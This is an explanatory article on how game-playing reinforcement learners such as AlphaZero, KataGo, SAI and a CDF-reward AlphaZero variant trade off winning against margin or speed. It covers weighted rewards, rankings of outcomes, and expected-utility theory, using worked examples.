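# Ranking Outcomes Instead of Weighting Rewards: What a Learner Gains and Loses

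## Rewards, weights and rankings of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. The designer chooses how to set the reward, which is fairly simple when they want one thing but harder when they want two. For example, someone training a program to play Go may want it to win and, when it wins, to win by a large margin.

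The usual way to train a program on two objectives is to score each one separately, multiply one score by a weight set by hand, and add the two. The alternative is to rank the outcomes from better to worse and train on the ranking alone. Researchers have tried this in board games, packing problems and, more recently, language models. The designer no longer has to choose a weight, which is hard to do. But a program that faces risky choices still has to give up some of one objective for some of the other, and something other than the designer's weight must then determine how much.

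### Policies, episodes and self-play

A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. It gives every available action a probability in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single game. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of an episode as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return of a policy as the average return over the episodes it produces. A board game usually gives a reward only at the end, so there is nothing to sum. The expected reward of a move is then the average of the possible final rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

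In self-play, a program learns from games against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way from the rules alone. During training, such programs choose their moves partly at random to explore. So even in a game without dice, the same move can lead to different endings.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the result of a game and its outcome. The result is only win, loss or draw, while the outcome is everything about the finished game that the designer cares about, such as a win by 3 points or a win in 40 moves.

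### A weight is a price

The weighted reward that Schmidt and colleagues set out to avoid gives the winner 1 + γm, where m is the margin of victory in points. The loser gets the negative, −(1 + γm). The 1 stands for the win itself and γ for the value of each point. γ is a hyperparameter, a number that the designer sets before training and that the learner does not learn. (Much of the literature uses the same letter for the rate at which later rewards lose value. Here it always means the weight on the margin.)

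A small example makes the effect of γ visible. The numbers are invented and the arithmetic comes from no published source. A program has to choose between two moves:

- Move A wins by 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses by 1 with probability 0.1.
- Move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.8 and loses by 1 with probability 0.2.

Their expected rewards are:

A: 0.9(1 + γ) − 0.1(1 + γ) = 0.8 + 0.8γ

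B: 0.8(1 + 20γ) − 0.2(1 + γ) = 0.6 + 15.8γ

The two are equal when 15γ = 0.2, or γ = 1/75 (about 0.0133). The program plays A when γ is below that value and B when it is above.

| γ | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.808 | 0.758 | A |
| 1/75 | 0.811 | 0.811 | either |
| 0.02 | 0.816 | 0.916 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.880 | 2.180 | B |

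Move B's chance of winning is ten percentage points lower than move A's, but its average margin is 15 points higher (15.8 against 0.8). The weight determines whether that trade is worthwhile, but its effect is hard to see from the formula. Weights of 0.01 and 0.02 both look small, yet the first produces a cautious player and the second produces one that risks the game for points.

### What an ordering contains

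A total ordering is a ranking in which any two outcomes can be compared, with ties allowed, and the comparisons are consistent, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent a ranking, with a higher number for a better option, exactly when it meets these conditions. The numbers represent only the order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three outcomes just as well as scores of 1, 2 and 300. An order-preserving transformation replaces one such set of numbers with another that keeps every comparison, including ties.

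The natural ranking for a game with margins is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) compare the entries of two outcomes from first to last and let the first difference decide. If the first entry is the result and the second is the margin, any win beats any loss, a win by 20 beats a win by 1, and a loss by 1 beats a loss by 20.

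Every positive γ yields this same ranking of outcomes, so the rewards at γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.02 are order-preserving transformations of each other. They still lead to different preferences between moves A and B, so the difference between the two players in the table does not come from their ranking of outcomes.

### When the order is enough

If each action leads to one certain outcome, an ordering of outcomes is enough to determine the best action, which is the one whose outcome ranks highest. Any order-preserving reward gives that outcome the highest number, so a program that maximises reward picks that action (or one of several, if they tie). For example, a program choosing between a certain win by 1 and a certain win by 20 makes the same move whether γ is one millionth or 100.

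Schmidt and colleagues rely on something like this when they say that, in theory, any reward that rises with the quality of the outcome could teach optimal play. In a game without chance, they are right about the play that learning should end in, because each move leads to one certain outcome between two perfect players. The claim is less secure if the learner still plays imperfect opponents or the game uses dice. They used the CDF reward, which is the share of recent games that had a worse outcome than the current one.

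Chance, or an opponent whose moves the program cannot predict, turns each action into a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. To compare moves A and B by expected reward, the program has to average the rewards of their possible outcomes. Those averages depend on the gaps between the rewards, which a ranking doesn't specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two even gambles, one between prizes scored 2 and 4 and the other between prizes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top score rises from 5 to 10, the ranking of the four prizes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

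In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) point out that a learner cannot add or average ordinal rewards, which give only an outcome's place in an ordering. "The action with the highest average reward" therefore has no meaning, and the best action needs another definition. They also hold that even scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1 is an arbitrary choice that may change how the learner behaves. That seems too strong when wins and losses are the only outcomes. Any scoring that puts a win above a loss makes expected reward rise with the chance of winning, so the best policy stays the same, although the scale can still affect how the program explores while looking for it. Their claim is more convincing when draws are possible. A draw scored at 0 is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, but a draw scored at −0.5 is worth only a one-in-four chance of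 winning, so the program will take much worse gambles to avoid it.

Some lotteries can be compared using only an ordering of outcomes. A move that wins by 20 with probability 0.9 and loses by 1 with probability 0.1 has a higher expected reward than move A under every order-preserving reward, because it is at least as likely as A to reach any given rank or better, and more likely to reach the top rank. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A is more likely to win by at least a narrow margin (0.9 against 0.8), B is more likely to win by 20 (0.8 against 0), and the ranking does not determine which of these advantages matters more.

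### What would settle it

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a designer would also have to rank the lotteries, not just the outcomes, and that the ranking must meet four conditions, or axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the two conditions for a total ordering, applied to lotteries. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, never changes which of them is preferable. Continuity requires that for any three options, ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

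By their theorem, preferences over lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that expected utility ranks the lotteries as the preferences do. The preferences determine the utilities except for their scale and origin. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them therefore changes no choice, much like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Widening only one of the gaps between utilities does change some choices.

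Moves A and B involve only three outcomes, so the theorem is easy to apply to them. The origin and scale of utility are free choices, so we can give a loss by 1 a utility of 0 and a win by 20 a utility of 1. That leaves only p, the utility of a win by 1. Move A is then worth 0.9p and move B is worth 0.8, so A is better exactly when p is above 8/9. From the ranking of outcomes, we know only that p is between 0 and 1. To find p, the designer has to state the preference described in the continuity axiom, which is the chance of a 20-point win, with a 1-point loss otherwise, that is just as good as a certain 1-point win. A designer who answers 8/9 has in effect chosen γ = 1/75. The two numbers carry the same information, but a person could at least argue about 8/9.

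Comparisons alone can thus express how much better one outcome is than another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the point in general form. If someone finds a coin flip between outcomes W and Z exactly as good as a coin flip between X and Y, they have said that W exceeds X by as much as Y exceeds Z, without putting a number on any of the four.

Philosophers and economists dispute the axioms, and for ranked objectives the doubtful one is continuity. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. A designer who ranks winning above any margin also rejects continuity, because any gamble between a 20-point win and a loss, however unlikely the loss, would then be worse than a sure narrow win. Shakerinava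 and colleagues recount that the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utilities can still represent preferences that meet the other three axioms but not continuity. Each lottery then gets a list of expected utilities instead of one, and the lists are compared lexicographically. With the expected result (win +1, loss −1) first and the expected margin second, move A has the list (0.8, 0.8) and move B the list (0.6, 15.8). A ranks higher because its first entry is larger, and it would still rank higher if B's margin were 2,000 points.

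No positive γ reproduces that rule across all lotteries. Suppose γ is only 0.0001 and a new move wins by 20 with probability 0.8992 and otherwise loses by 1. Under the strict rule, A ranks higher because it wins slightly more often, but the new move has the higher expected weighted reward, 0.80019 against 0.80008. With a smaller γ, the program will give up less of its chance of winning for extra points, but it will still give up some. "Result first, margin second" therefore agrees with every positive weight when it ranks finished games, but with none when it ranks expected values.

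### Ranking outcomes and ranking policies

When an environment involves chance, a policy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Bowling and colleagues therefore define preferences over distributions of histories, where a history is a complete record of what the program observed and did. One policy is better than another when its distribution is preferred. Preferences over single histories are enough only in a deterministic environment.

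Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat an ordering of trajectories and an ordering of policies as two different kinds of task. A reward captures the first if the returns of individual trajectories come out in the right order, and the second if the expected values of the policies do. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world with a goal square and a fire to show why they want a full ordering and not just a best policy. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not distinguish a policy that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Subramani and colleagues also define an objective as a total ordering of policies. They add that in practice training often stops short of the best policy, so the order among the others affects what the learner ends up doing.

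Two designers can therefore rank every finished game the same way and still choose different policies, one preferring the policy that plays A and the other the policy that plays B. A weighted reward orders outcomes by their rewards and policies by their average rewards. A ranking orders only the outcomes, so the learning algorithm has to order the policies by turning ranks into a quantity it can maximise. Different algorithms do this differently.

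## Go programs: choosing between winning and winning by more

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and at the end each scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also receives a fixed bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. A player therefore wins exactly when their margin is positive, so ranking finished games by margin alone gives the same order as ranking them by result first and margin second. Designers of Go programs have nonetheless turned results and margins into training signals in very different ways, and the programs differ in how they play and how often they win.

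### Slack moves under a win-only reward

AlphaZero receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Before each move, it explores many possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network estimates the chance of winning from each position the search reaches, and the search averages these estimates to score the available moves. An extra point therefore has no value unless it changes the chance of winning.

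A win-only reward leads to slack moves, which give away points without changing the winner. In *SAI* (2019), Morandin, Amato and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of a published game by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which was also rewarded only for winning. When a program is almost certain to win, a good endgame move and one that throws away two points can both have an estimated winning chance of 0.99, and any real difference between them is smaller than the network's errors. Some slack moves are useful because giving up two points can remove the last risk of losing, and a win-only reward favours such a move however many points it gives up. It is hard to tell from a game record whether a slack move made the win safer or just wasted points.

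Morandin and colleagues tried to measure how common slack moves are by having two programs each play 200 games on a 9×9 board against a weak version of SAI, their own program. Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, won all 200. A strong version of SAI, set to pursue points, won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program, without knowing which program had played which game, and found slack moves in 9 of Leela Zero's and 2 of SAI's. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. SAI's six losses seem to have resulted from pursuing those extra points, although the two programs also used different networks.

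Slack moves also make the margin a poor measure of strength. SAI played a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur rated close to professional level, using settings that valued only the win. It won the first game by 2.5 points. The organisers then raised SAI's handicap by two points after each SAI win. SAI won with handicaps of 2 and 4 points, lost with 6 as White and then won with 6 as Black. The first game would have misled anyone who used it to judge the gap between the players or to learn good endgame play.

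In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and one of them always succeeds, so there is no margin of victory. AlphaZero's reward therefore fully describes the outcome, but it still does not distinguish one winning move from another. This makes it harder to test what the program has learned, because in a position with several ways to win, it could ignore a pattern and win anyway, and the test would show very little. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero could use standard connection patterns. They built positions in which the program would lose if it missed the expected reply. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the connection patterns in these forced positions.

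### KataGo: a curve for points

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, gives points a value of their own. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu defines the utility of a final margin x as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, c is the weight on the score, b is the width of the board (9 to 19) and x₀ is the margin at the centre of the curve. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day main training run and to 0.4 after that.

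The arctangent is steep near its centre and flattens out on both sides, so the score term stays between −c and +c. With c at 0.4, any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6, so every win still ranks above every loss. Near the centre, on a 19×19 board, one more point adds about 0.013 to the utility, as much as raising the chance of winning by 0.67 percentage points. On a 9×9 board, the same point is worth about 1.4 percentage points because b is smaller.

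Points far from the centre are worth much less. With the curve centred on zero, the first 20 points of a lead add about 0.21 on the large board, but going from 60 to 80 adds only 0.02. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple and likely improvements near the expected score. A linear weight would also encourage the program to pursue very large but unlikely gains and to avoid large but unlikely losses.

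A fixed curve would bring slack moves back once the program was far ahead, where the curve is flat. KataGo therefore sets x₀ before each search to the average final margin that its network predicts. If the network predicts a 60-point win, the next 20 points are worth 0.21 again. Although the weight on score is set by hand, the same outcome can therefore have different utilities at different moments. A 20-point win is worth about 1.21 when the network predicts an even score and exactly 1 when it already predicts a 20-point win.

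The weight c still matters. If the curve is centred on 8 points on a 19×19 board, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the program's choice from the earlier section's move B, which risks the game for points, to move A.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, not to make it win more often. He also notes that the term helps training, because KataGo plays its practice games to the end without resigning, and the score still gives it something to learn from after the winner is clear.

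KataGo also uses the score in a way that requires no trade-off. Its network learns to predict the final margin and the owner of each intersection, as well as the winner. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, but the ownership labels show where the prediction was wrong. In Wu's comparison runs, these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even for networks as strong as human professionals.

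The extra predictions also have hand-set weights, such as 0.02 for each of two measures of error in the predicted score. Wu calls these weights "mostly guesses". He chose them so that the added terms would have roughly 10 to 40 per cent as much influence on training as the main ones. A bad guess could slow learning, but it would not change which outcomes the program tries to reach. A designer can therefore use the margin to teach a program about the game without rewarding it for a larger margin.

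### SAI: an imaginary handicap

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, is built around a different question: how likely is a player to win if someone hands them x extra points? Its network answers with a curve for each position:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. A large β makes the curve steep, meaning that the lead reliably predicts the result. The ordinary chance of winning is ρ(0), and the chance of winning by more than 10 points is ρ(−10).

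To learn the curve, the program must train on similar positions with different komi. During self-play, it has a 2 per cent chance of starting a new branch at each position. In the new branch, it changes the komi so that the network estimates that both sides are equally likely to win, then plays on. Each branch still ends only in a win or a loss, but the program can learn how the chance of winning changes with the score from many such results at different komi. In earlier work on a 7×7 board, Morandin and colleagues could not get accurate curves without the branches.

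The curve can prevent slack moves. Suppose a player leads by 10 points after komi and β is 1. A move that wastes 3 points lowers the chance of winning from 0.99995 to 0.9991, a drop that a search can easily miss. But if the opponent had 10 extra points, the position would be even, and the same waste would lower the chance from 0.50 to 0.05.

SAI evaluates moves under imaginary bonuses of this kind, whose size is controlled by two hand-set numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ. A value of 0 gives no bonus, and a value of 1 gives a bonus that makes the position even. A value of 0.5 brings the winning chance halfway to even, so in the example the opponent would get about 8.9 imaginary points. If SAI is behind, it gets the imaginary points instead. SAI averages the chance of winning over all bonuses between those set by μ and λ.

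Morandin and colleagues tried different settings in matches of 400 games. The table gives averages for three strong networks playing White against an equally strong opponent and against their weakest test opponent. Margins are in points.

| λ | μ | Wins, equal opponent | Margin when winning | Wins, weak opponent | Margin when winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
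| 0.5 | 0 | 61.8% | 11.4 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.8% | 16.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

The margins cover only the games that SAI won, so they leave out how heavily it lost when a risk failed. Even so, they show how much the trade-off between winning and winning by more depends on the opponent. With μ at 0, moving λ from 0 to 1 lowered SAI's win rate against the weak opponent by 0.7 percentage points and raised its average winning margin by 9.1 points. Against the equal opponent, the same change lowered the win rate by 11.9 percentage points and raised the margin by only 4.7 points. SAI therefore lost about thirty times as much of its win rate per extra point against the equal opponent, with the same settings. With both λ and μ at 1, it won less often against an equal opponent than with μ at 0.5, and by smaller margins.

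One remedy was to have SAI pursue points only when it estimated its chance of winning at above 70 per cent, a threshold set by hand, like λ and μ. With λ at 1 and μ at 0.5, this raised its win rate against the equal opponent from 50.8 to 60.0 per cent and its average winning margin from 16.5 to 17.1 points.

Playing for points can also help a program that has almost no chance of winning. In one set of 9×9 games, the weak opponent started with two stones on the board, a severe handicap for SAI. With λ at 0, two of the three strong networks won less than 5 per cent of these games. Raising λ to 0.5 increased their wins to 12.0 and 22.5 per cent, while the third network showed no clear change. When every move appears to lose, the estimated chance of winning does little to help a program choose between them, but keeping the score close can still let it benefit from the opponent's mistakes. During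 training, however, Morandin and colleagues mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1, because higher values weakened the program.

### Leela Zero Score: points alone

In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) trained Leela Zero Score on a 9×9 board using only the final score difference, with no separate reward for winning. In theory this should be enough, because perfect play for points also wins whenever a win is possible, but Go programmers widely believe that training on the score fails. All the figures below come from the paper's first version, from January 2022. A major revision from January 2023 replaced it and supplies the theoretical explanation.

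In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself. A newly trained network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games between the two. Pasqualini and colleagues enlarged the network at 900,000 games, saw no relevant improvement over the next 400,000, and stopped after about 1.4 million.

They then matched the best network against SAI networks of different strengths. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

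| Approximate rating of the SAI network | Leela Zero Score's win rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.985 |
| 2,500 | 0.925 |
| 3,000 | 0.480 |
| 3,500 | 0.155 |

After further matches, Pasqualini and colleagues put Leela Zero Score about 1,500 points below SAI at the same amount of self-play. By the Elo formula, it would win one game in 5,623. That figure is an extrapolation, and the formula seems to overestimate large gaps. Leela Zero Score was level with a network rated 3,000, so it should have won about 5 per cent of its games against one rated 3,500, but it won 15.5 per cent. The reward may not explain the whole difference between the programs, because SAI also trained on games with varying komi and mostly promoted new networks without testing them. Still, these details are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

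Leela Zero Score also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong human amateur because it chased extra points in balanced positions. Human players routinely sacrifice points to improve their chance of winning, but the program could not.

The revised version attributes this weakness to uncertainty. The best policy for winning takes risks when it is behind and avoids them when it is ahead, while a policy that maximises the average score does neither. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a player is about to lose by 3 points. A quiet move keeps the loss at 3, while an invasion wins by 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses by 15. The invasion has an average margin of −10.75, so a program that maximises the score plays the quiet move and certainly loses. When it is ahead, the same program can take needless risks. It prefers a move that wins by 20 half the time and loses by 5 the other half, for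 an average margin of 7.5, to a certain win by 1. Wu notes that strong human players choose simple positions when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing.

Go has no dice, but a network with imperfect judgement cannot work out how an unclear position will end. Pasqualini and colleagues propose that a deterministic game then behaves like a game of chance, with more variation in the score where the position is less certain. They tested this on AlphaZero-like software with the help of a human expert and report that it held. The argument from perfect play is therefore little help in practice, because the learner has to choose between gambles long before it plays well enough to know the outcomes.

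Leela Zero Score and KataGo rank finished games in the same order, but they differ in how much more they value one result than the next. For Leela Zero Score, turning a 1-point loss into a 1-point win is worth 2 points, the same as increasing a win from 19 points to 21. For KataGo, on a 19×19 board with c at 0.4 and the curve centred on zero, the first change is worth about 2.03 and the second about 0.01.

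Rewarding the score can produce a stronger player. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two tree-search programs for Carcassonne, a game in which players draw tiles at random and score points by placing them. One program counted a simulated win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the other used the difference in scores. With 400 simulations, the program that used the score difference won 48 games to 2 when it moved second and 45 to 4 when it moved first. This is probably because a small number of simulated wins and losses gives only a crude estimate of each move, while the margins carry more information. Larger rewards may also have contributed, since they make this kind of search explore less unless the designer rescales them.

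### What the hand-set numbers buy

| Program | Numbers that set the trade-off | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | No extra points, except where they make a win more likely |
| KataGo | c, at 0.5 and then 0.4, with a hand-chosen curve | Larger margins at a limited cost in wins |
| SAI | λ and μ, sometimes with a threshold of 50 or 70 per cent | Larger margins, adjustable from game to game |
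| Leela Zero Score | None | Nothing that protects a win from the pursuit of points |

In KataGo's formula, with c at 0.4, the score term can vary by less than 0.8 in total, and each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so no gain in margin can make up for a 40-point drop in the chance of winning. A linear weight on the margin sets no such limit. SAI's settings don't guarantee one either, but its users can change them without retraining the network, because the network has learned the whole curve.

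AlphaZero and Leela Zero Score need none of these numbers, but their designers still set a trade-off between winning and scoring more points when they decided what to count. In AlphaZero, an extra point is worth nothing by itself, while in Leela Zero Score, a win is worth only the points that separate it from a loss.

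## The opposition game: rewards computed from rank among recent games

The Go programs' designers either set the trade-off between winning and scoring with hand-picked numbers or counted only one of the two. Schmidt and colleagues wanted to avoid both approaches. In their variant of AlphaZero, the designer supplies only a total ordering of outcomes, which the program turns into CDF rewards. They tested it on a very small board game, where the program was meant to win and to do so quickly.

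### From a rank to a reward

The player's CDF reward for an outcome is the fraction of recent outcomes that are worse. The name comes from the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of observations that lie below each value.

The table shows the calculation for two invented sets of 100 recent games, one from early in training and one from later. For simplicity, it treats all losses as equally bad.

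| Outcome | Games, early | Reward, early | Games, later | Reward, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Draw | 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Win in 15 moves | 40 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Win in 11 moves | 20 | 0.80 | 65 | 0.35 |

Early on, winning in 11 moves instead of 15 adds 0.40 to the reward. Later it adds only 0.04, because few recent games ended in a slower win. The order of the four outcomes stays the same.

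The program trains in generations of 25 self-play games. The set of recent games is a sliding window of the last five generations, or 125 games. Before the first game the window is empty, so every outcome has the same reward and the program plays at random.

This design seems flawed because, if both players were perfect, every game from the same starting position would end the same way, and the window would contain almost nothing to compare with. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the program still explores at random during self-play, so worse outcomes keep entering the window, and their method needs only a rough picture of which outcomes are common and which are rare. But this makes the rewards depend partly on how much the program explores.

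Each player needs its own ranking of the games in the window, because a good outcome for one is bad for the other. The program keeps a CDF only for the first player and derives the second player's reward from it. It also rescales each reward f from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], using 2f − 1, so that the two players' rewards add up to zero.

If one side has an advantage, a win can therefore earn a negative reward. Suppose the first player wins two thirds of recent games and loses the rest. Its slowest win ranks above only the losses, so f is 1/3 and the rescaled reward is −1/3. The second player gets +1/3 for losing that game. This does no harm because the program compares moves available to the same player, and a slow win still earns that player more than any loss.

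### Why the network predicts outcomes

*MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and its successors, describes the two outputs, or heads, of AlphaZero's network. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates how the game will end. Training moves the value head's estimate closer to the final reward of each stored game.

A value head's estimates can go out of date when rewards keep changing. The value head might learn that a position is worth 0.8 because it usually leads to a win in 11 moves. A few generations later, the same win might be worth only 0.35, although the position and its likely ending have not changed.

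Schmidt and colleagues therefore replaced the value head with an outcome head. It has five outputs: the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw, the number of plies (moves by one player) left if the player wins, and the number left if the player loses. The program adds the plies already played to the number left to get the length of the whole game, then looks up the reward for that outcome in the current CDF.

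In their example, the network gives a win a probability of 0.60, a loss 0.35 and a draw 0.05. It predicts 11 plies for a win and 14 for a loss. If F is the current CDF reward, the value of the position is

0.60 · F(win in 11) + 0.35 · F(loss in 14) + 0.05 · F(draw)

The paper leaves F as a symbol, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the conversion. If the three rewards are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50, the value is 0.48 + 0.07 + 0.025 = 0.575. If the rewards later become 0.60, 0.10 and 0.40 as the window changes, the same prediction yields 0.36 + 0.035 + 0.02 = 0.415. The value changes even if the network learns nothing new. The search then uses these values exactly as AlphaZero does.

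Predicting outcomes also lets a designer start training with an ordinary reward and switch to the CDF reward later without discarding the network. The network also doesn't need to learn how the plies already played affect the reward, because the program calculates that.

But the outcome head predicts only one length for a win and one for a loss. Training penalises the squared error in each length, which pushes the prediction towards the average. A position that leads equally often to a win in 5 plies and a win in 25 therefore gets the same prediction as a certain win in 15. The average rewards of these two positions can be quite different, since F need not fall evenly with length. Schmidt and colleagues present the design as a compromise between predicting a single outcome and predicting a separate probability for every possible outcome. Separate probabilities would represent the mix of short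 and long wins properly, but would need a very large output in a game with many outcomes.

### Virtual matches and the win bonus

The CDF reward of a game is also its average score in matches that pair it with every other game in the window, as long as no two outcomes tie. In a match, two players meet twice, swapping sides between the games, and whoever has the better outcome overall wins. If each player wins once, the faster winner takes the match. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any two recorded games can be paired into such a match after the fact.

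A designer can then award 1 point for winning both games but only α, a number below 1, for winning on the tiebreak. This win bonus separates wins from losses by a gap of about 1 − α on the scale from −1 to +1. Schmidt and colleagues offer it for cases where the ordering leaves out something important, such as how much more a win matters than a loss. They acknowledge that α is an additional hyperparameter.

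Their formulas for wins, losses and draws are fairly long, but for a large window they reduce to

reward = α(2f − 1) + (1 − α)r + a constant

where r is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant is the same for every outcome and so doesn't affect the choice of move. With α at 1, this is the plain CDF reward. With α at 0, only the result counts, as in AlphaZero. In between, the program maximises a weighted sum of its rank and its result, and the designer is again choosing a weight by hand.

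### A race between two kings

The opposition game is a simplified chess endgame in which each player has only a king. The kings start on opposite back ranks and move one square at a time in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or by reaching the far side of the board. Schmidt and colleagues used a board 3 squares wide and 9 long, and declared a draw after 180 plies.

They chose this game because they could compare the program with a perfect player, and because many positions have several winning moves, some faster than others. In one sample position, one move wins in 11 plies, another in 15, and all the others lose. Each king can start on any of three squares, and with perfect play the first player wins from six of the nine starting positions.

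They trained agents with four different rewards:

| Reward | How it scores a game | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Slow to stop making moves that ran out the clock, and never reached perfect play |
| Hand-tuned | Falls evenly from +1 for an immediate win to 0 at the time limit, with the negative for a loss | Reached perfect play quickly |
| CDF | 2f − 1 | Started slowly, then learned quickly |
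| CDF with a win bonus | As above, with α at 0.5 | Learned faster at first, then stalled for a while |

After every generation, each agent played an 18-game match against the perfect player, with two games from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored the match with the hand-tuned reward. No agent can outscore a perfect player, so they reversed the sign and called the units demerits. A score of 0 means perfect play, and 18 would mean losing every game instantly.

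The primitive agents made slack moves in winning positions, and against a perfect opponent these delays could last until the time limit and turn a win into a draw. They also failed to resist for as long as possible in lost positions, because every loss earned −1. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found something similar in the two-player games Connect Four and Chomp, where plain AlphaZero became strong in self-play but did not reliably match the games' exact solutions.

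The agent with the CDF reward started slowly because it had to fill its window with random games before it could tell good outcomes from bad ones. It then improved quickly, without being given a number for how much a faster win was worth. From this, Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their method learns perfect play in about the same time as AlphaZero.

The agent with the win bonus stalled near 5 demerits. It repeatedly chose moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, until the games timed out. A 15-ply win is worth 1 − 15/180, or about 0.92, and a timeout is worth nothing. If timeouts caused all 5 demerits, the agent was timing out in five or six of the nine games it could have won. The bonus may have caused this, because with α at 0.5 it halves the reward for winning faster. But Schmidt and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the stall may have been due to chance.

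Scoring the matches with the hand-tuned reward favours the agents that were trained to maximise it. This mainly affects scores before agents reach perfect play. The game involves no chance, so an agent with 0 demerits would also be perfect under any other reward that ranks the outcomes in the same order. The comparison with the primitive reward is less informative, because those agents had no reason to win quickly and the scoring penalised them for winning slowly.

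The game is also tiny, with at most 1,404 positions for two kings on 27 squares and either player to move. The program's search made 180 visits before every move, so it could explore a good part of the game each time. Nothing in the game is uncertain once the players are good enough. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn from ranks, but not how it would trade a greater chance of winning for a faster win.

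### The window sets the trade-off

Moves A and B from the first section do require such a choice. Move A wins by 1 point with probability 0.9, and move B wins by 20 with probability 0.8. Both otherwise lose by 1. With F as the CDF reward, their expected rewards are

A: 0.9 F(win by 1) + 0.1 F(loss by 1)

B: 0.8 F(win by 20) + 0.2 F(loss by 1)

Subtracting one from the other shows that B is better exactly when

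F(win by 20) − F(win by 1) > ⅛ [F(win by 1) − F(loss by 1)]

The ordering doesn't settle this inequality, but the window does. Here are two invented windows:

| | F(loss by 1) | F(win by 1) | F(win by 20) | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.80 | B |
| Second window | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 | A |

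The designer supplied the same ranking for both windows. In the first, 30 per cent of recent games ended in a win by at least 1 point but less than 20, so going from the narrow win to the large one overtakes many games. In the second, only 5 per cent ended that way, while 60 per cent ended in a draw or a loss by 1, so avoiding the loss matters more.

A designer could have produced these choices with the weighted reward 1 + γm. Setting γ to 0.1875 would space the three outcomes as the first window does, and setting it to 0.0088 would space them as the second does. The implied weight changes by a factor of about 21 between the windows, even though nobody changed a setting.

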